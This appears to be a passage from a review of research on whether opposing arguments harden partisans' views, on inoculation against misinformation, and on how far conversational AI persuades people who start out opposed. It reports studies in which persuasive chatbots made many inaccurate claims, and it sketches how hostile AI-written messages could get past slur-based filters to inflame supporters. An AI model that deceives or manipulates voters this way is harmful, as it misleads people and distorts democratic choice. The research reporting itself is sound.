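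In the last two experiments, the model attacked people's positions harshly. A supporter of free public universities read that her idea was "absolutely absurd" and that it was time to "stop expecting handouts". Velez and Liu also replaced the old measures with two that gave scores more room to rise. Attitude defence is how willing a person is to stand up for her position, for example in a public interview or a campus speech. Attitude extremity is how much she is willing to sacrifice for it. In the fourth experiment, 13% of people scored the maximum on defence and fewer than 1% on extremity.

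| Experiment | Participants | Message | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,782 | Short, calm arguments | No change in agreement; certainty down 0.9 out of 100 in one comparison of four |
| 2 | 1,137 | Short, calm arguments | No change in agreement; certainty down by up to 0.18 on a nine-point scale |
| 3 | 2,000 recruited | Passionate, civil paragraph | Agreement down 0.51 on a seven-point scale; no change in certainty |
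| 4 | 2,017 | Hostile paragraph | Defence up 0.19; extremity up 0.18 |
| 5 | 1,922 in all | Civil paragraph | Defence down 0.22; no reliable change in extremity (+0.09) |
| 5 | (same experiment) | Hostile paragraph | No change in defence (−0.02); extremity up 0.20 |

The hostile paragraphs hardened attitudes, but the evidence is weaker than it first appears. The fifth experiment replicated the rise in extremity but not the rise in defence. The civil paragraph also raised extremity, by about half as much, and the difference between the two increases is not much larger than the statistical uncertainty, so it is hard to tell how much of the rise came from hostility and how much from being contradicted at all. In the fifth experiment, the civil paragraph lowered defence on a measure that had room to rise, so a ceiling effect can't be the whole reason civil arguments hadn't backfired in the earlier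 experiments.

The new measures also concern what people would do for their position, and Velez and Liu did not report that anyone adopted a more radical one. Someone who feels insulted may want to fight back without becoming surer that she is right. Velez and Liu similarly suggest that people may respond to aggression with aggression. If so, insults might also provoke people about issues they hardly care about. These experiments did not test that, because the hostile paragraphs attacked only issues that participants had named as important.

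### What hostility does to evidence

Kim's *Evidence Can Change Partisan Minds but Less So in Hostile Contexts* studied hostility by keeping the evidence the same and changing the context in which people read it. Its two experiments included a total of 6,020 people, made up of Democrats, Republicans and some independents. Both concerned the Affordable Care Act, the health insurance law that Republicans call Obamacare, which was still fiercely disputed.

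In the first experiment, which did not vary hostility, 1,514 people read strong or weak evidence that the law was raising or lowering health costs. Partisans on both sides shifted their views towards the evidence, even when it was unwelcome. Strong evidence shifted views more than weak evidence, but weak evidence did not make people more biased. When Kim asked again about 80 and 160 days later, most of the effects had faded, and partisans had forgotten welcome information as readily as unwelcome information.

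In the second experiment, with 4,506 people, Kim randomly varied hostility in two ways. Before reading about the law, some partisans wrote about what dissatisfied them about their own party, while others wrote about why they preferred it and disliked the other one. The second task widened the gap between their feelings towards the two parties by 6 to 7 degrees on a 100-degree scale, roughly half the increase in the United States over three decades. Kim also wrote civil and uncivil versions of each message with the same facts. The uncivil message in favour of the law called Republicans in Washington "idiotic".

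When people had criticised their own party and read a civil message, an opposing message moved them 6 percentage points towards its conclusion and a congenial one moved them 4. When they had written against the other party, read an uncivil message, or both, the opposing message moved them only 3 points and the congenial one 7. Hostility therefore halved the effect of opposing messages without reversing it, and in some cases removed it entirely. For example, a civil message in favour of the law did not move Republicans who had just written about their dislike of Democrats, but it moved other Republicans by 6 points.

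This is stronger evidence of motivated reasoning than most of the older experiments, because Kim assigned the hostility at random. People in the calm and hostile conditions therefore had, on average, the same values, knowledge and prior attitudes. But Kim had no group that skipped the writing task, and people who have just listed their own party's faults may be unusually open to the other side. Some of the difference could come from that openness instead of from hostility.

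Kim's figures also show how people could grow further apart without any backfire. Suppose a partisan reads one message from each side and the two effects add together. In the calm condition, the opposing message moves her 6 points away from her party's view and her own side's message moves her 4 points back, so she ends 2 points closer to her opponents. In the hostile conditions, she moves 3 points away and 7 points back, so she ends 4 points further from them, even though the opposing message persuaded her a little.

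### Polite machines and provoking ones

Velez and Liu found that opposing arguments hardened opinion only when they were uncivil, a condition that an AI system avoids by arguing patiently and politely. Their civil messages either left committed people's views unchanged or moved them slightly towards the other side, even on the issues those people cared about most. A chatbot can also repeat a user's mistaken claim before correcting it. In their review, Swire-Thompson and colleagues found little support for some researchers' fear that repetition would make the claim feel familiar and therefore true, and in several studies repeating the claim just before the correction helped.

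A polite chatbot can't control what mood a user arrives in, however. The Republicans in Kim's study ignored a civil message because of something they had written a few minutes earlier, and a user who has come straight from an angry argument online may do the same. The chatbot would then probably fail to persuade her, but not push her further away, since opposing messages did not have that effect overall even in Kim's hostile conditions.

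Someone who wanted to harden opinion could use the same findings. A campaign could, for example, send its own supporters abusive messages that seem to come from the other side, hoping to make those supporters more willing to speak out or make sacrifices for the cause. Velez and Liu got both civil and hostile paragraphs from GPT-3 just by changing its instructions. They screened the output with content filters and found no derogatory terms, so a safeguard that looks for slurs would probably have let the hostile paragraphs through.

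Using opposing arguments to harden people's views may not be worth the trouble. The hardening was small, Velez and Liu measured it right after a single paragraph, and only one of their two measures rose both times. They tested written paragraphs, not conversations. In a conversation, a hostile chatbot could keep provoking someone, but that person could also close the window. Kim's results suggest it would be simpler to stir up dislike of the other party and then give people arguments for what they already believe.

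## Does earlier exposure to attack make a belief harder to shift?

Opposing arguments rarely harden people's opinions immediately, but they may change how people respond to the next attack. Someone who has already heard the case against her candidate and found an answer to it should be harder to persuade when a chatbot makes the same case. In the early 1960s the psychologist William McGuire built a theory on this idea and called it inoculation, by analogy with vaccination. Inoculation exposes people to a weakened or explained form of a persuasive attack so that they resist the real one.

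### Beliefs that nobody had attacked

McGuire (1961), in *The Effectiveness of Supportive and Refutational Defenses in Immunizing and Restoring Beliefs*, assumed that people protect their beliefs mainly by avoiding opposing arguments, and only rarely by collecting supporting ones. He compared such people to someone raised in a germ-free environment. They are very confident because their beliefs have never been challenged, but they have no practice defending them against a strong attack.

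Inoculation is supposed to use threat and refutation to make a belief harder to shift. Threat is the person's realisation that her belief is open to attack, which gives her a reason to look for support. Refutation gives her answers to particular objections and some practice in dealing with them.

McGuire tested the theory on beliefs so widely shared that hardly anyone had ever had to defend them. He called these cultural truisms and chose four about health, including that everyone should brush their teeth after every meal and see a doctor once a year. He told 168 students at the University of Illinois that they were helping to develop a test of analytic thinking, and had them underline the main points in passages of about 600 words. Some passages attacked a truism by developing two objections to it in detail, and others defended one. A supportive defence gave two reasons for the belief, while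 a refutational defence raised two objections and answered them. One objection to annual check-ups, for example, was that they would swamp medical facilities. The attack then used either the objections that students had seen refuted or new ones.

The table shows the students' average belief on a 15-point scale. Where they read both a defence and an attack, the defence came first.

| Defence | Belief with no attack | After an attack with refuted objections | After an attack with new objections |
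|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.44 | – | 9.94 |
| Supportive | 13.48 | – | 10.54 |
| Refutational | 11.30 | 12.16 | 9.96 |
| Both | 12.62 | 11.51 | 11.25 |

A single attack lowered undefended students' belief by 2.5 points. Refutation protected students almost completely against the objections it had covered but did nothing against new ones. The supportive defence produced the highest belief before any attack but very little resistance to one. McGuire pointed out that how much a defence strengthens a belief is a poor guide to how well it protects that belief.

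Timing may partly explain the failure against new objections. McGuire cites two earlier experiments in which the attack came two days or a week after the refutation, and in those the refutation did protect people against objections they hadn't seen. He suggested that people who have just learned that a truism is vulnerable need time to think of arguments for it. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Inoculation Theory* (Banas and Rains, 2010) later combined 54 tests of the theory. Inoculation messages produced more resistance than supportive messages or no message, and new objections did not reliably overcome that resistance. But greater threat did not reliably produce greater resistance, so the evidence that inoculation works is better than the evidence for McGuire's explanation of it.

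### Sheltered partisans and practised ones

If McGuire's results carry over to politics, a voter whose friends and family all agree with her may hold her party loyalty much as his students held their views on toothbrushing. Hearing her candidate praised every day would work like the supportive defence. She would report complete certainty in a survey, but a well-made case against the candidate might still move her a long way. Another voter with the same opinion but a politically divided family might report less certainty and still move less, because she has spent years answering her relatives' objections.

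McGuire doubted that all his findings would apply to controversial beliefs. Few people expect to hear a case against brushing their teeth, but partisans know that many people disagree with them. McGuire expected people who know their beliefs are disputed to make better use of supportive arguments, because they already see the need for them, and perhaps to avoid refutations as unpleasant reminders of the other side's case.

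Partisans also often hear the other side's arguments from friendly commentators, who bring them up to answer or ridicule them. This is close to a refutational defence, so a voter who never talks to an opponent could still be well prepared for the arguments her own side likes to rebut. She would be most exposed to an argument her side never mentions. A chatbot is well placed to find one because it can try several objections in a conversation and stay with the one she can't answer.

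Direct tests of this are scarce. Quereshi and Strauss (1980), in *Immunization of a controverted belief through group discussion*, extended the theory to contested beliefs. They included an earlier attack in a group discussion because they thought an attack would inoculate people only if they defended the position themselves. The results favoured their hypothesis at the 5% significance level. That is encouraging, but it is one short paper, and practice in a discussion group is very different from years spent in a like-minded or divided town.

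Velez and Liu found a hint in the other direction. Their passionate paragraphs worked better on people who knew more about politics and had presumably met more objections. But knowledge is an unreliable proxy for exposure, because Taber and Lodge's best-informed students mostly chose to read their own side. It is plausible that partisans who have rarely met objections are easier to shift, but this is nearly untested. A good test would take equally certain partisans, randomly assign some to practise against strong objections, and some weeks later challenge all of them with objections that none had practised.

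### Inoculation as a treatment

Most recent research treats inoculation, often called "prebunking", as a remedy for misinformation and applies it to subjects on which people already disagree. 1619 Education traces this shift to the psychologist Sander van der Linden, who came across McGuire's papers while studying public opinion on climate change. In this account, McGuire thought inoculation worked only on beliefs that nobody had challenged, while van der Linden thought it could also help people who had already met the misinformation. Their views may be closer than this account suggests, because McGuire's 1961 paper predicts only that *different* defences would work best on controversial beliefs.

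The review *Processing of misinformation as motivational and cognitive biases* describes an early experiment on climate change that used a message about the scientific consensus and a false claim that no such consensus exists. Inoculating people against the false claim preserved most of the message's benefit, among Republicans as well as Democrats.

Later treatments teach people to recognise manipulation techniques, so one treatment can cover many claims. In the browser game *Bad News*, players spend about 15 minutes producing fake news and gathering followers with six techniques, including impersonation, conspiracy theories and trolling. Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues instead used five short videos on techniques such as scapegoating and false dichotomies (*Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media*, 2022). In six randomised experiments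 with 6,464 people, the videos helped people recognise the techniques and tell trustworthy content from untrustworthy. The researchers then ran videos as YouTube advertisements in a field study of 22,632 people. In a quiz within 24 hours, viewers recognised the technique about 5% to 10% more often than a control group.

*Prebunking misinformation techniques in social media feeds* (van der Linden, Louison-Lavoy and colleagues, 2026) found a larger effect on Instagram. British users aged 18 to 34 saw a 19-second video about emotional manipulation, which included an invented headline linking yoga to a "terrifying full body cancer". Some days later, a poll asked users about another headline. Of those who had seen the video, 60% identified the emotional manipulation, compared with 38% of the control group. Five months later, the figures were 66% and 44%.

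There are several reasons to be cautious about these numbers. Instagram's advertising system did not allow true random assignment, only about 1% of users answered the poll, and the treated group included only people who had watched at least half the video. The people who answered after five months were probably not the ones who had answered at first. The poll had one question with two possible answers, and the headline was manipulative, so a user who had come to suspect every headline would have answered correctly.

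Recognising a technique in a quiz is also easier than noticing it unprompted. *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed* (Wang, Phillips and colleagues, 2025) examined this problem for emotional language in a simulated feed. *Psychological inoculation protects against the social media infodemic* (McPhedran, Ratajczak and colleagues, 2023) reported better results with 2,430 people in Britain. Inoculation reduced engagement with real misinformation posts on a simulated platform more than labels marking the posts as false did.

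How long the protection lasts varies a good deal. The climate review reports full protection when the false claim came a week after the treatment. The Instagram result lasted five months, but van der Linden and colleagues note that inoculation often wears off, and that how well people remember the treatment is one of the best predictors of how fast this happens. Short treatments on a single technique protect against less than complicated ones do, but their protection lasts longer. Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation*, found that reminders aimed at strengthening memory prolong resistance.

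### Better judgement or more doubt?

People who reject more fake headlines after a treatment may have become better at spotting fakes, or they may have started to doubt all headlines. Researchers can't distinguish these two effects if they test people only on fake headlines. Signal detection theory, a method for analysing yes-or-no judgements, separates them by comparing people's responses to real and fake headlines.

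It needs two figures. The hit rate is the share of true headlines that a person accepts as true, and the false alarm rate is the share of false headlines that she accepts as true. The function z converts each share into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. Pfänder and Altay (2025), in *Belief in & interventions against misinformation*, give the standard formulas:

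d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

Discrimination, d′, is the ability to tell true from false. Response bias, c, is the general tendency to reject, and it is zero for someone who tends neither to accept nor to reject. Suppose a reader judges 100 true and 100 false headlines, then a similar set after a treatment. The table shows her starting point and three possible outcomes.

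| Reader | True headlines accepted | False headlines accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before treatment | 70 | 30 | 1.05 | 0 |
| After: doubts everything more | 51 | 15 | 1.06 | 0.51 |
| After: judges better | 85 | 15 | 2.07 | 0 |
| After: rejects more fakes, accepts as many true headlines | 70 | 15 | 1.56 | 0.26 |

In all three outcomes, the reader accepts half as many false headlines as before, but in the first she has learned nothing about telling true from false and also rejects 19 more true headlines.

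In *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023) argued that something like this had happened with the games. They reanalysed five published papers on *Bad News* and a similar game about COVID-19, *Go Viral!*. They measured discrimination as the chance that a participant rates a random true item as more reliable than a random fake one, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. They measured bias on a scale from −1 to 1, where positive values mean a tendency to reject items. In one *Bad News* experiment, discrimination rose from 0.73 to 0.75 among players and from 0.70 to 0.71 in the control group, so the game added almost nothing. Bias rose from 0.07 to 0.24 among players, but only from 0.03 to 0.07 in the control group.

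They consider this a serious drawback, because rejecting the truth can do more damage than believing a falsehood. For example, someone who dismisses good evidence that vaccines work may endanger other people more than someone who blames COVID-19 on phone masts.

The largest dataset they reanalysed fits their conclusion less well. Among 13,564 people who played *Bad News* online, discrimination rose from 0.88 to 0.91 and bias from −0.09 to 0.04. Players accepted true items about as often as before and rejected more of the false ones, as in the last row of the table, so they had not come to doubt everything. This is not strong evidence that the game works, because there was no control group and players rated the same five items both times, only two of which were true.

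Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2025) replied with *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*, which applied the same kind of analysis to 33 experiments with 37,025 participants. It found that both games and videos made people better at telling real information from misinformation, without making them more inclined to reject information in general. An earlier meta-analysis of 42 studies, *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation*, similarly found that inoculation lowered the credibility of misinformation by 0.36 standard deviations and raised that of real information by 0.20, although it did not reliably reduce people's intention to share misinformation.

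The larger body of evidence therefore favours the reply. The reply's weakness is that two of the people who wrote it, van der Linden and Stephan Lewandowsky, helped to develop many of these treatments. In June 2025, a few months before the reply appeared, Pfänder and Altay, who began their own meta-analysis of misinformation treatments, wrote that it was not yet clear whether such treatments make people better at telling true news from false or just more sceptical. They also give a reason to worry about even a small rise in suspicion. In 203 of the 303 results in their earlier review of 67 papers, people made more mistakes about true news than about false news, so a treatment that increases doubt would add to the more common mistake.

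Even a real improvement in discrimination may not address partisans' main problem, myside bias, which is the tendency to accept claims that suit one's views and reject those that don't. In *Susceptibility to misinformation as a signal detection problem*, Gawronski, Ng and colleagues (2026) separate this out as a third factor. A loyal voter might be good at spotting fakes overall and still accept most of the ones that flatter her party. A treatment could raise her d′ by making her better at catching the other side's lies, and the average would not show that the improvement was one-sided.

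*Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries* shows why it helps to sort claims by which side they support as well as by whether they are true. A treatment that encouraged accuracy made people slightly better at judging false claims that favoured delaying climate action. It had no meaningful effect on how they judged false claims that supported climate action, or true claims on either side.

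### AI as the vaccine, and as the thing to resist

AI can write the inoculation. *AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors* (Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 5,432 registered American voters in the two weeks before the 2024 presidential election. Some participants read an article by GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, or talked to a chatbot based on it. The article or chatbot explained and refuted two rumours, either about non-citizens voting or about dead and impossibly old people on the voter rolls. A control group received AI-written material on a neutral subject, such as making a plan to vote. Everyone then read published articles that spread the rumours, and rated their agreement with the rumours from 0 to 10.

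The prebunking lowered agreement by 0.32 points, and by 0.20 points in a second survey about a week later. Republicans had started at around 7, independents at 4.4 and Democrats at 2.5, and agreement fell in all three groups right after the treatment. Because Republicans started so high, the prebunking talked many of them out of a rumour they already believed, more than it protected them from a new one. The effect was small, but it moved the group with the strongest beliefs against its prior attitudes.

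Prebunking one topic also lowered belief in rumours about the other by 0.48 points, a larger drop than for the rumours it addressed, possibly because participants had just read articles promoting the rumours on their own topic, which would have raised belief in them. McGuire's theory predicts this kind of spillover if a sense of threat makes people more alert in general. General cynicism about elections could also have lowered the ratings, since all the claims were false. But prebunking also raised confidence in the national vote count, by 0.16 points overall and 0.25 among Republicans, which cynicism would not have done. This gain was no longer detectable after the election, when the result had shifted partisans' confidence by much more.

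The chatbot reduced belief in the rumours about as much as the article did, although only 11% of participants were assigned to articles, too few to reveal a small difference. *Conversational Inoculation to enhance resistance to misinformation* describes a smaller experiment, in which 61 people each took four short lessons on health topics, one by reading, one by writing, one by talking to a chatbot and one as a control. Debating with the chatbot worked better than reading, according to its project page. That fits the idea that people benefit from practice in defending a belief, but such a small study on health can't establish much about party politics.

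Videos about emotional language may not help much against a persuasive chatbot that is calm and offers facts. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* tested a simpler approach in two experiments with a total of 3,208 Americans. Participants talked to a model instructed to change their minds about housing policy in one experiment and about one of 15 political questions in the other. Beforehand, some of them read a few sentences warning that language models can be prompted to persuade and may present only one side.

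Without a warning, views moved about 8 points towards the model's side on a scale from 0 to 100. The warning reduced the movement by 48%, plus or minus about 11 percentage points. In points the reduction was modest, at 1.8 on housing and 3.2 on the other questions, where the estimate was of borderline statistical significance. The percentage reduction did not vary detectably across topics or between factual and emotional appeals. Telling people which side the model would argue for also made no detectable difference.

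In McGuire's terms, this was threat without refutation, because participants received no counterarguments and had no time to prepare any. The warning may have made them argue back harder during the conversation, or it may have led them to give less weight to what the model said, like the reader in the Bayesian formula who doubts her source. Their trust in generative AI as a whole fell by a statistically insignificant 0.8 points out of 100, so any loss of trust seems to have been confined to that conversation.

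The experiments don't show whether the warning made people more discerning. In every conversation, the model tried to persuade people on an issue with reasonable arguments on both sides. No group talked to an AI that was correcting a plain factual mistake, so the warning might weaken useful corrections just as much. The model also argued against everyone who began with a clear opinion, so the warning protected whatever people already believed. It would have helped partisans keep more of their views whether they were right or wrong.

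## How far does conversational AI move people who start out opposed?

In those experiments, an AI moved people who got no warning by about 8 points, although most of them had started out opposed to its position. Larger experiments since late 2025 have compared opponents with other people, and most have found that opponents move more. This doesn't by itself show that commitment exposes people to AI persuasion, because opponents start further from the AI's position and so may move more even if they resist harder.

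### Chatbots that campaigned for a candidate

The best-known test on voters, *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, *Nature*, December 2025), randomly assigned 2,306 Americans to talk to a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 election. Each person exchanged three rounds of messages with the chatbot, which had instructions to stay respectful and factual and to fit its case to the person's stated political preferences (Vargiu and Nai, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, 2025). Participants placed themselves on a scale from 0 (Harris) to 100 (Trump) before and after the conversation. Lin and colleagues ran similar experiments around the 2025 elections in Canada (Mark Carney and Pierre Poilievre) and Poland (Rafał Trzaskowski and Karol Nawrocki).

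| Election | Participants | Difference between the two chatbots | Difference when the chatbots had to avoid facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 2,306 | 2.9 points | – |
| Canada | 1,530 | 10.0 points | 4.2 points |
| Poland | 2,118 | 9.9 points | 2.2 points |

These figures compare two groups that both talked to a persuasive chatbot. In Canada, people who talked to the pro-Poilievre chatbot ended up 10 points closer to Poilievre than people who talked to the pro-Carney one. If both chatbots were equally persuasive, each moved the average person by about 5 points. Most other experiments compare one chatbot with no persuasion, so Lin and colleagues' averages need to be halved to be comparable with those results.

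The small American effect also varied by topic. The difference between the chatbots was about 4 points when they discussed the candidates' policies and about 2 when they discussed their personalities. The chatbots also changed some people's voting intentions. The share who said they would vote for Harris was 3 points higher after talking to the pro-Harris chatbot than after talking to the pro-Trump one. The corresponding differences for each candidate were 8 to 10 points in Canada and 6 to 9 in the first round in Poland.

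### Did opponents really move more?

According to Vargiu and Nai, the American chatbots had their strongest effects on people who initially opposed the candidate being promoted. This finding is less secure than the figures in the table because the candidate experiments had no group that talked to a neutral chatbot. Lin and colleagues had to compare people's ratings before and after the conversation to measure how far opponents moved, as distinct from supporters.

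Regression to the mean distorts that comparison, because extreme ratings tend to drift towards the middle. If a Harris voter who starts at 3 talks to the pro-Trump chatbot, upward drift can look like persuasion. A Trump voter who starts at 97 will tend to drift down, which hides some of the same chatbot's effect on him. The comparison therefore overstates the effect on opponents and understates it on supporters.

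There are signs of such drift in the data. Among Carney supporters in Canada who had said they were 100% likely to vote, the stated likelihood fell by 1.2 points after a conversation with the *pro*-Carney chatbot. Lin and colleagues attribute similar falls in Poland to regression to the mean. A drift of about a point hardly matters in Canada, where the chatbots' effects were large, but it matters a good deal in the United States, where they were smaller.

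Comparing the two chatbots removes the drift, because both groups drift alike, but it can't separate the chatbots' effects. Suppose the two chatbots leave Canadians who start at 90, close to Poilievre, 10 points apart. The pro-Carney chatbot may have lowered their scores by 9 points and the pro-Poilievre one raised them by 1, or each may have moved them by 5 in its own direction. The experiment would show the same 10-point gap in both cases, although only in the first are people far easier to move when they oppose the chatbot's candidate than when they support him.

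### Why a bigger shift can come with stronger resistance

Even a perfectly measured difference in how far opponents and supporters move wouldn't show that opponents are more vulnerable. Suppose a chatbot argues for a position at 100 and everyone closes 12% of the gap between their starting point and 100. A person who starts at 20 has an 80-point gap and moves 9.6 points, while a person who starts at 80 has a 20-point gap and moves 2.4. The opponent moves four times as far, although both respond to the argument in the same way.

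The share of the gap is the fraction from the Bayesian formula, which shrinks as people become more certain. In the last row of the table, the opponent is twice as resistant as everyone else.

| Person | Start | Share of the gap closed | Movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supporter | 80 | 12% | 2.4 |
| Undecided | 50 | 12% | 6.0 |
| Opponent | 20 | 12% | 9.6 |
| Opponent with a strong attitude | 20 | 6% | 4.8 |

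The strongly opposed person's commitment has halved the effect on her, but she still moves twice as far as the supporter, so she would look more persuadable if we compared only points. To learn whether commitment protects people, researchers have to compare people who start at the same distance from the message, or at least report the share of that distance each group closes.

The rule also makes a prediction about Lin and colleagues' experiments. Call the share *g* and the starting point *x*. One chatbot pulls a person up by *g* × (100 − *x*), and its rival pulls her down by *g* × *x*. The difference between them is

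*g* × (100 − *x*) + *g* × *x* = 100*g*

which is the same wherever she starts. In Canada and Poland, the difference between the chatbots indeed did not vary detectably with people's initial preference. In the United States it was slightly larger among people who started closer to Trump. On this reading, people closed about 10% of the gap in Canada and Poland and 3% in the United States. The fit is encouraging but not decisive, because the difference would also be constant if every chatbot moved everyone by the same number of points.

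### Strong opinions on psychedelic drugs

Lin and colleagues' fourth experiment comes closer to measuring people's resistance to persuasion separately from their initial distance from the chatbot's position. It concerned a 2024 Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise some psychedelic substances. People with strong views either talked to a chatbot that argued against those views or went into a control group. People in between talked to a chatbot that argued for either a yes or a no vote.

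| Starting view | Participants | Comparison | Difference in support | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong opponents | 99 | Chatbot in favour against control | +14.8 | About 15% |
| In between | 193 | Chatbot in favour against chatbot opposed | 22.7 | About 23% |
| Strong supporters | 209 | Chatbot opposed against control | −5.6 | About 6% |

The last column is calculated with the gap-closing rule, assuming that people with strong views started near the ends of the scale. People in between moved about 11 points (half of 22.7) in response to a single chatbot. Strong opponents moved further in points but closed a smaller share of the gap, as expected for people with stronger attitudes. Strong supporters resisted much more, closing only about a quarter of the share that people in between did.

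With only 99 strong opponents, the true effect on them could be between 6 and 24 points, so their apparent resistance may be due to chance, though that is a less likely explanation for the supporters' resistance. A "strong" view here also means only an extreme rating, and some of these people may not have been very certain. Still, the experiment had a control group, and its results suggest, if anything, that people at the extremes are harder to move than others.

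### Opponents of British policies

The British experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, published in *Science* the same month, are much larger and compare persuasion by one chatbot with no persuasion. In them, 42,357 people took part a total of 76,977 times. Each time, they rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked to one of 19 models for about nine minutes on average, and rated their agreement again.

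Conversations moved people 9.4 points on average, and moved those who initially disagreed 15.2 points. The comparison had a control group, so regression to the mean can't explain the larger shift among opponents.

Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated how persuasive an AI could be with every advantage they had tested: personal data and the most persuasive models, instructions and training. They used machine learning to select the 500 conversations predicted to be most persuasive, then measured their effect. The average effect was 15.9 points overall and 26.1 points among people who had initially disagreed.

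Opponents started further from the position the AI argued for, which can explain these numbers. Suppose the average participant began at 50 and the average opponent at 20.

| AI | Average movement | Share of a 50-point gap | Opponents' movement | Share of an 80-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | 9.4 | 19% | 15.2 | 19% |
| Most persuasive | 15.9 | 32% | 26.1 | 33% |

The starting points are invented, though plausible, and different ones would change the shares. If opponents began at 30 on average, they closed slightly more of the gap than other people. Even so, the published results are consistent with opponents being no more open to argument than the average participant, but not with opponents simply dismissing what an AI tells them.

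### The part that facts play

Opponents may also move because the AI tells them things they haven't heard. Hackenburg and colleagues gave models one of eight sets of instructions, such as to tell stories, appeal to the person's moral values, or ask about the person's views before arguing. Models told to provide facts and evidence were the most persuasive, moving people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a model told only to be as persuasive as it could. Across the eight strategies, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Lin and colleagues' chatbots lost more than half of their effect in Canada, and more than three quarters in Poland, when they argued without facts.

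If conversational AI persuades people mainly by informing them, a good case for a position can teach its opponents more than its supporters, who have probably heard it already. This would fit the earlier evidence that partisans move towards unwelcome information even while they criticise it. Persuading opponents this way sounds harmless as long as the information is true.

The AI's claims were often inaccurate. An AI fact-checker, whose ratings agreed well with those of professionals, judged 81% of the claims in the British experiments to be accurate. But the most persuasive models became less accurate when instructed to use facts. For a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, the share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. In the 500 most persuasive conversations, the AI made 22.5 claims on average and 30% were inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16% in a typical conversation. Vargiu and Nai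 note that in all three countries in Lin and colleagues' experiments, the chatbots that promoted right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those that promoted their opponents.

The false claims don't seem to explain why the AI was persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make up information, it became slightly less accurate but no more persuasive. David Rand, who worked on both papers, said in the Science News article *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* that lies aren't more compelling than the truth. A model that has to produce twenty facts in a few minutes probably makes false claims because it runs out of good ones.

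This account fits newer models less well. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, reused Hackenburg and colleagues' instructions telling models to provide information. The instructions made Claude Sonnet 4.5 somewhat more persuasive but nearly halved GPT-5's persuasive effect. Conversations with more sources and numbers were no more persuasive than others. Chen and colleagues also point out that forbidding a model to use facts may make it worse at conversation in general. If so, experiments like those in Canada and Poland would exaggerate how much facts matter.

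### Newer models and expert rivals

Chen and colleagues tested seven models on 19,145 Americans. In their second experiment, in November 2025, the chatbots always argued against the participant's view, either on raising the federal minimum wage to $15 or on letting illegal immigrants pay the lower college fees that states charge their residents. The main results are the share of people the chatbots won over, compared with a placebo group, rather than the average change in opinion.

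The four models changed the minds of 17 to 26 percent of people who had opposed these policies, but only 8 to 12 percent of those who had supported them. Democrats tend to favour these policies, so the result might mean that conservatives are easier to persuade. Chen and colleagues also suggest that the models may argue better for the Democratic side, or that the two issues or the conservatives who sign up for paid surveys may be unusual.

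Counting converts can make strong opponents look hard to persuade even when they move further than mild ones. Someone mildly against a policy needs only a small shift to end up in favour, while someone strongly against it may move much further and still not support it. Average movement on a scale from 0 to 100 has the opposite bias and makes strong opponents look easier to persuade, so the two kinds of study can give opposite impressions of the same people.

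*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments, run from October 2025 to May 2026, that used both measures. AI models competed with human persuaders, including 56 elite debaters, to change British people's minds about ten policies. Participants were not told whether they were talking to a person or a machine. In the two main experiments, AI moved people 13.9 points compared with a control group. The debaters moved them 8.3 points, although they had chosen the issues and prepared for hours. Among people who initially opposed the policy, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to a human, depending on the group of persuaders.

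The AI's lead over the humans was 8.7 points among people whose initial support was fairly low (the 25th percentile) and 3.7 points among those whose support was fairly high (the 75th). This is also roughly the pattern that distance would produce, because if an AI closes a larger share of the gap than a human does, its lead shrinks as the gap gets smaller. Hackenburg and colleagues also mention that high initial support leaves less room to move. Of the 14 characteristics they tested, including political ones, the only other one that clearly changed the lead was knowledge of the issue, with a smaller lead among people who knew more. But these results measure only the AI's advantage over humans, so they would not reveal a group that resisted both equally.

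The AI's advantage seems to have come from the number of claims it made, about 37 checkable ones per conversation. When the researchers limited it to the length and speed of a human typist, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Participants were poor at noticing false claims. Whether they felt their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of claims that were inaccurate.

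### Two opposite cases about feminism

Spoken conversations give a similar result, with a complication. In *The AI's Poker Face*, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) asked 616 people in Britain to rate, from 0 to 10, whether feminism had gone too far or not far enough. Some then talked aloud with GPT-4o for about ten minutes. The researchers told the model to maintain one view or the other, or gave it no instructions about its view, but never told it to persuade. A control group recorded their own opinions.

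The model shifted people by about 1 point when it argued that feminism had not gone far enough, and by 0.4 points in the other direction when it argued that feminism had gone too far. In the first case, each additional point of initial disagreement added about a quarter of a point to the shift. Ratings in the control group did not drift towards the middle, so here too opponents really did move more. In the second case, people who disagreed with the model did not move detectably more than others.

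That could mean that feminists hold their views more firmly, or that they heard a weaker case. When the model defended feminism, it addressed the stated reasons of 83% of the people who disagreed with it. When it criticised feminism, it did so for only 25%, and it hedged and changed the subject more often.

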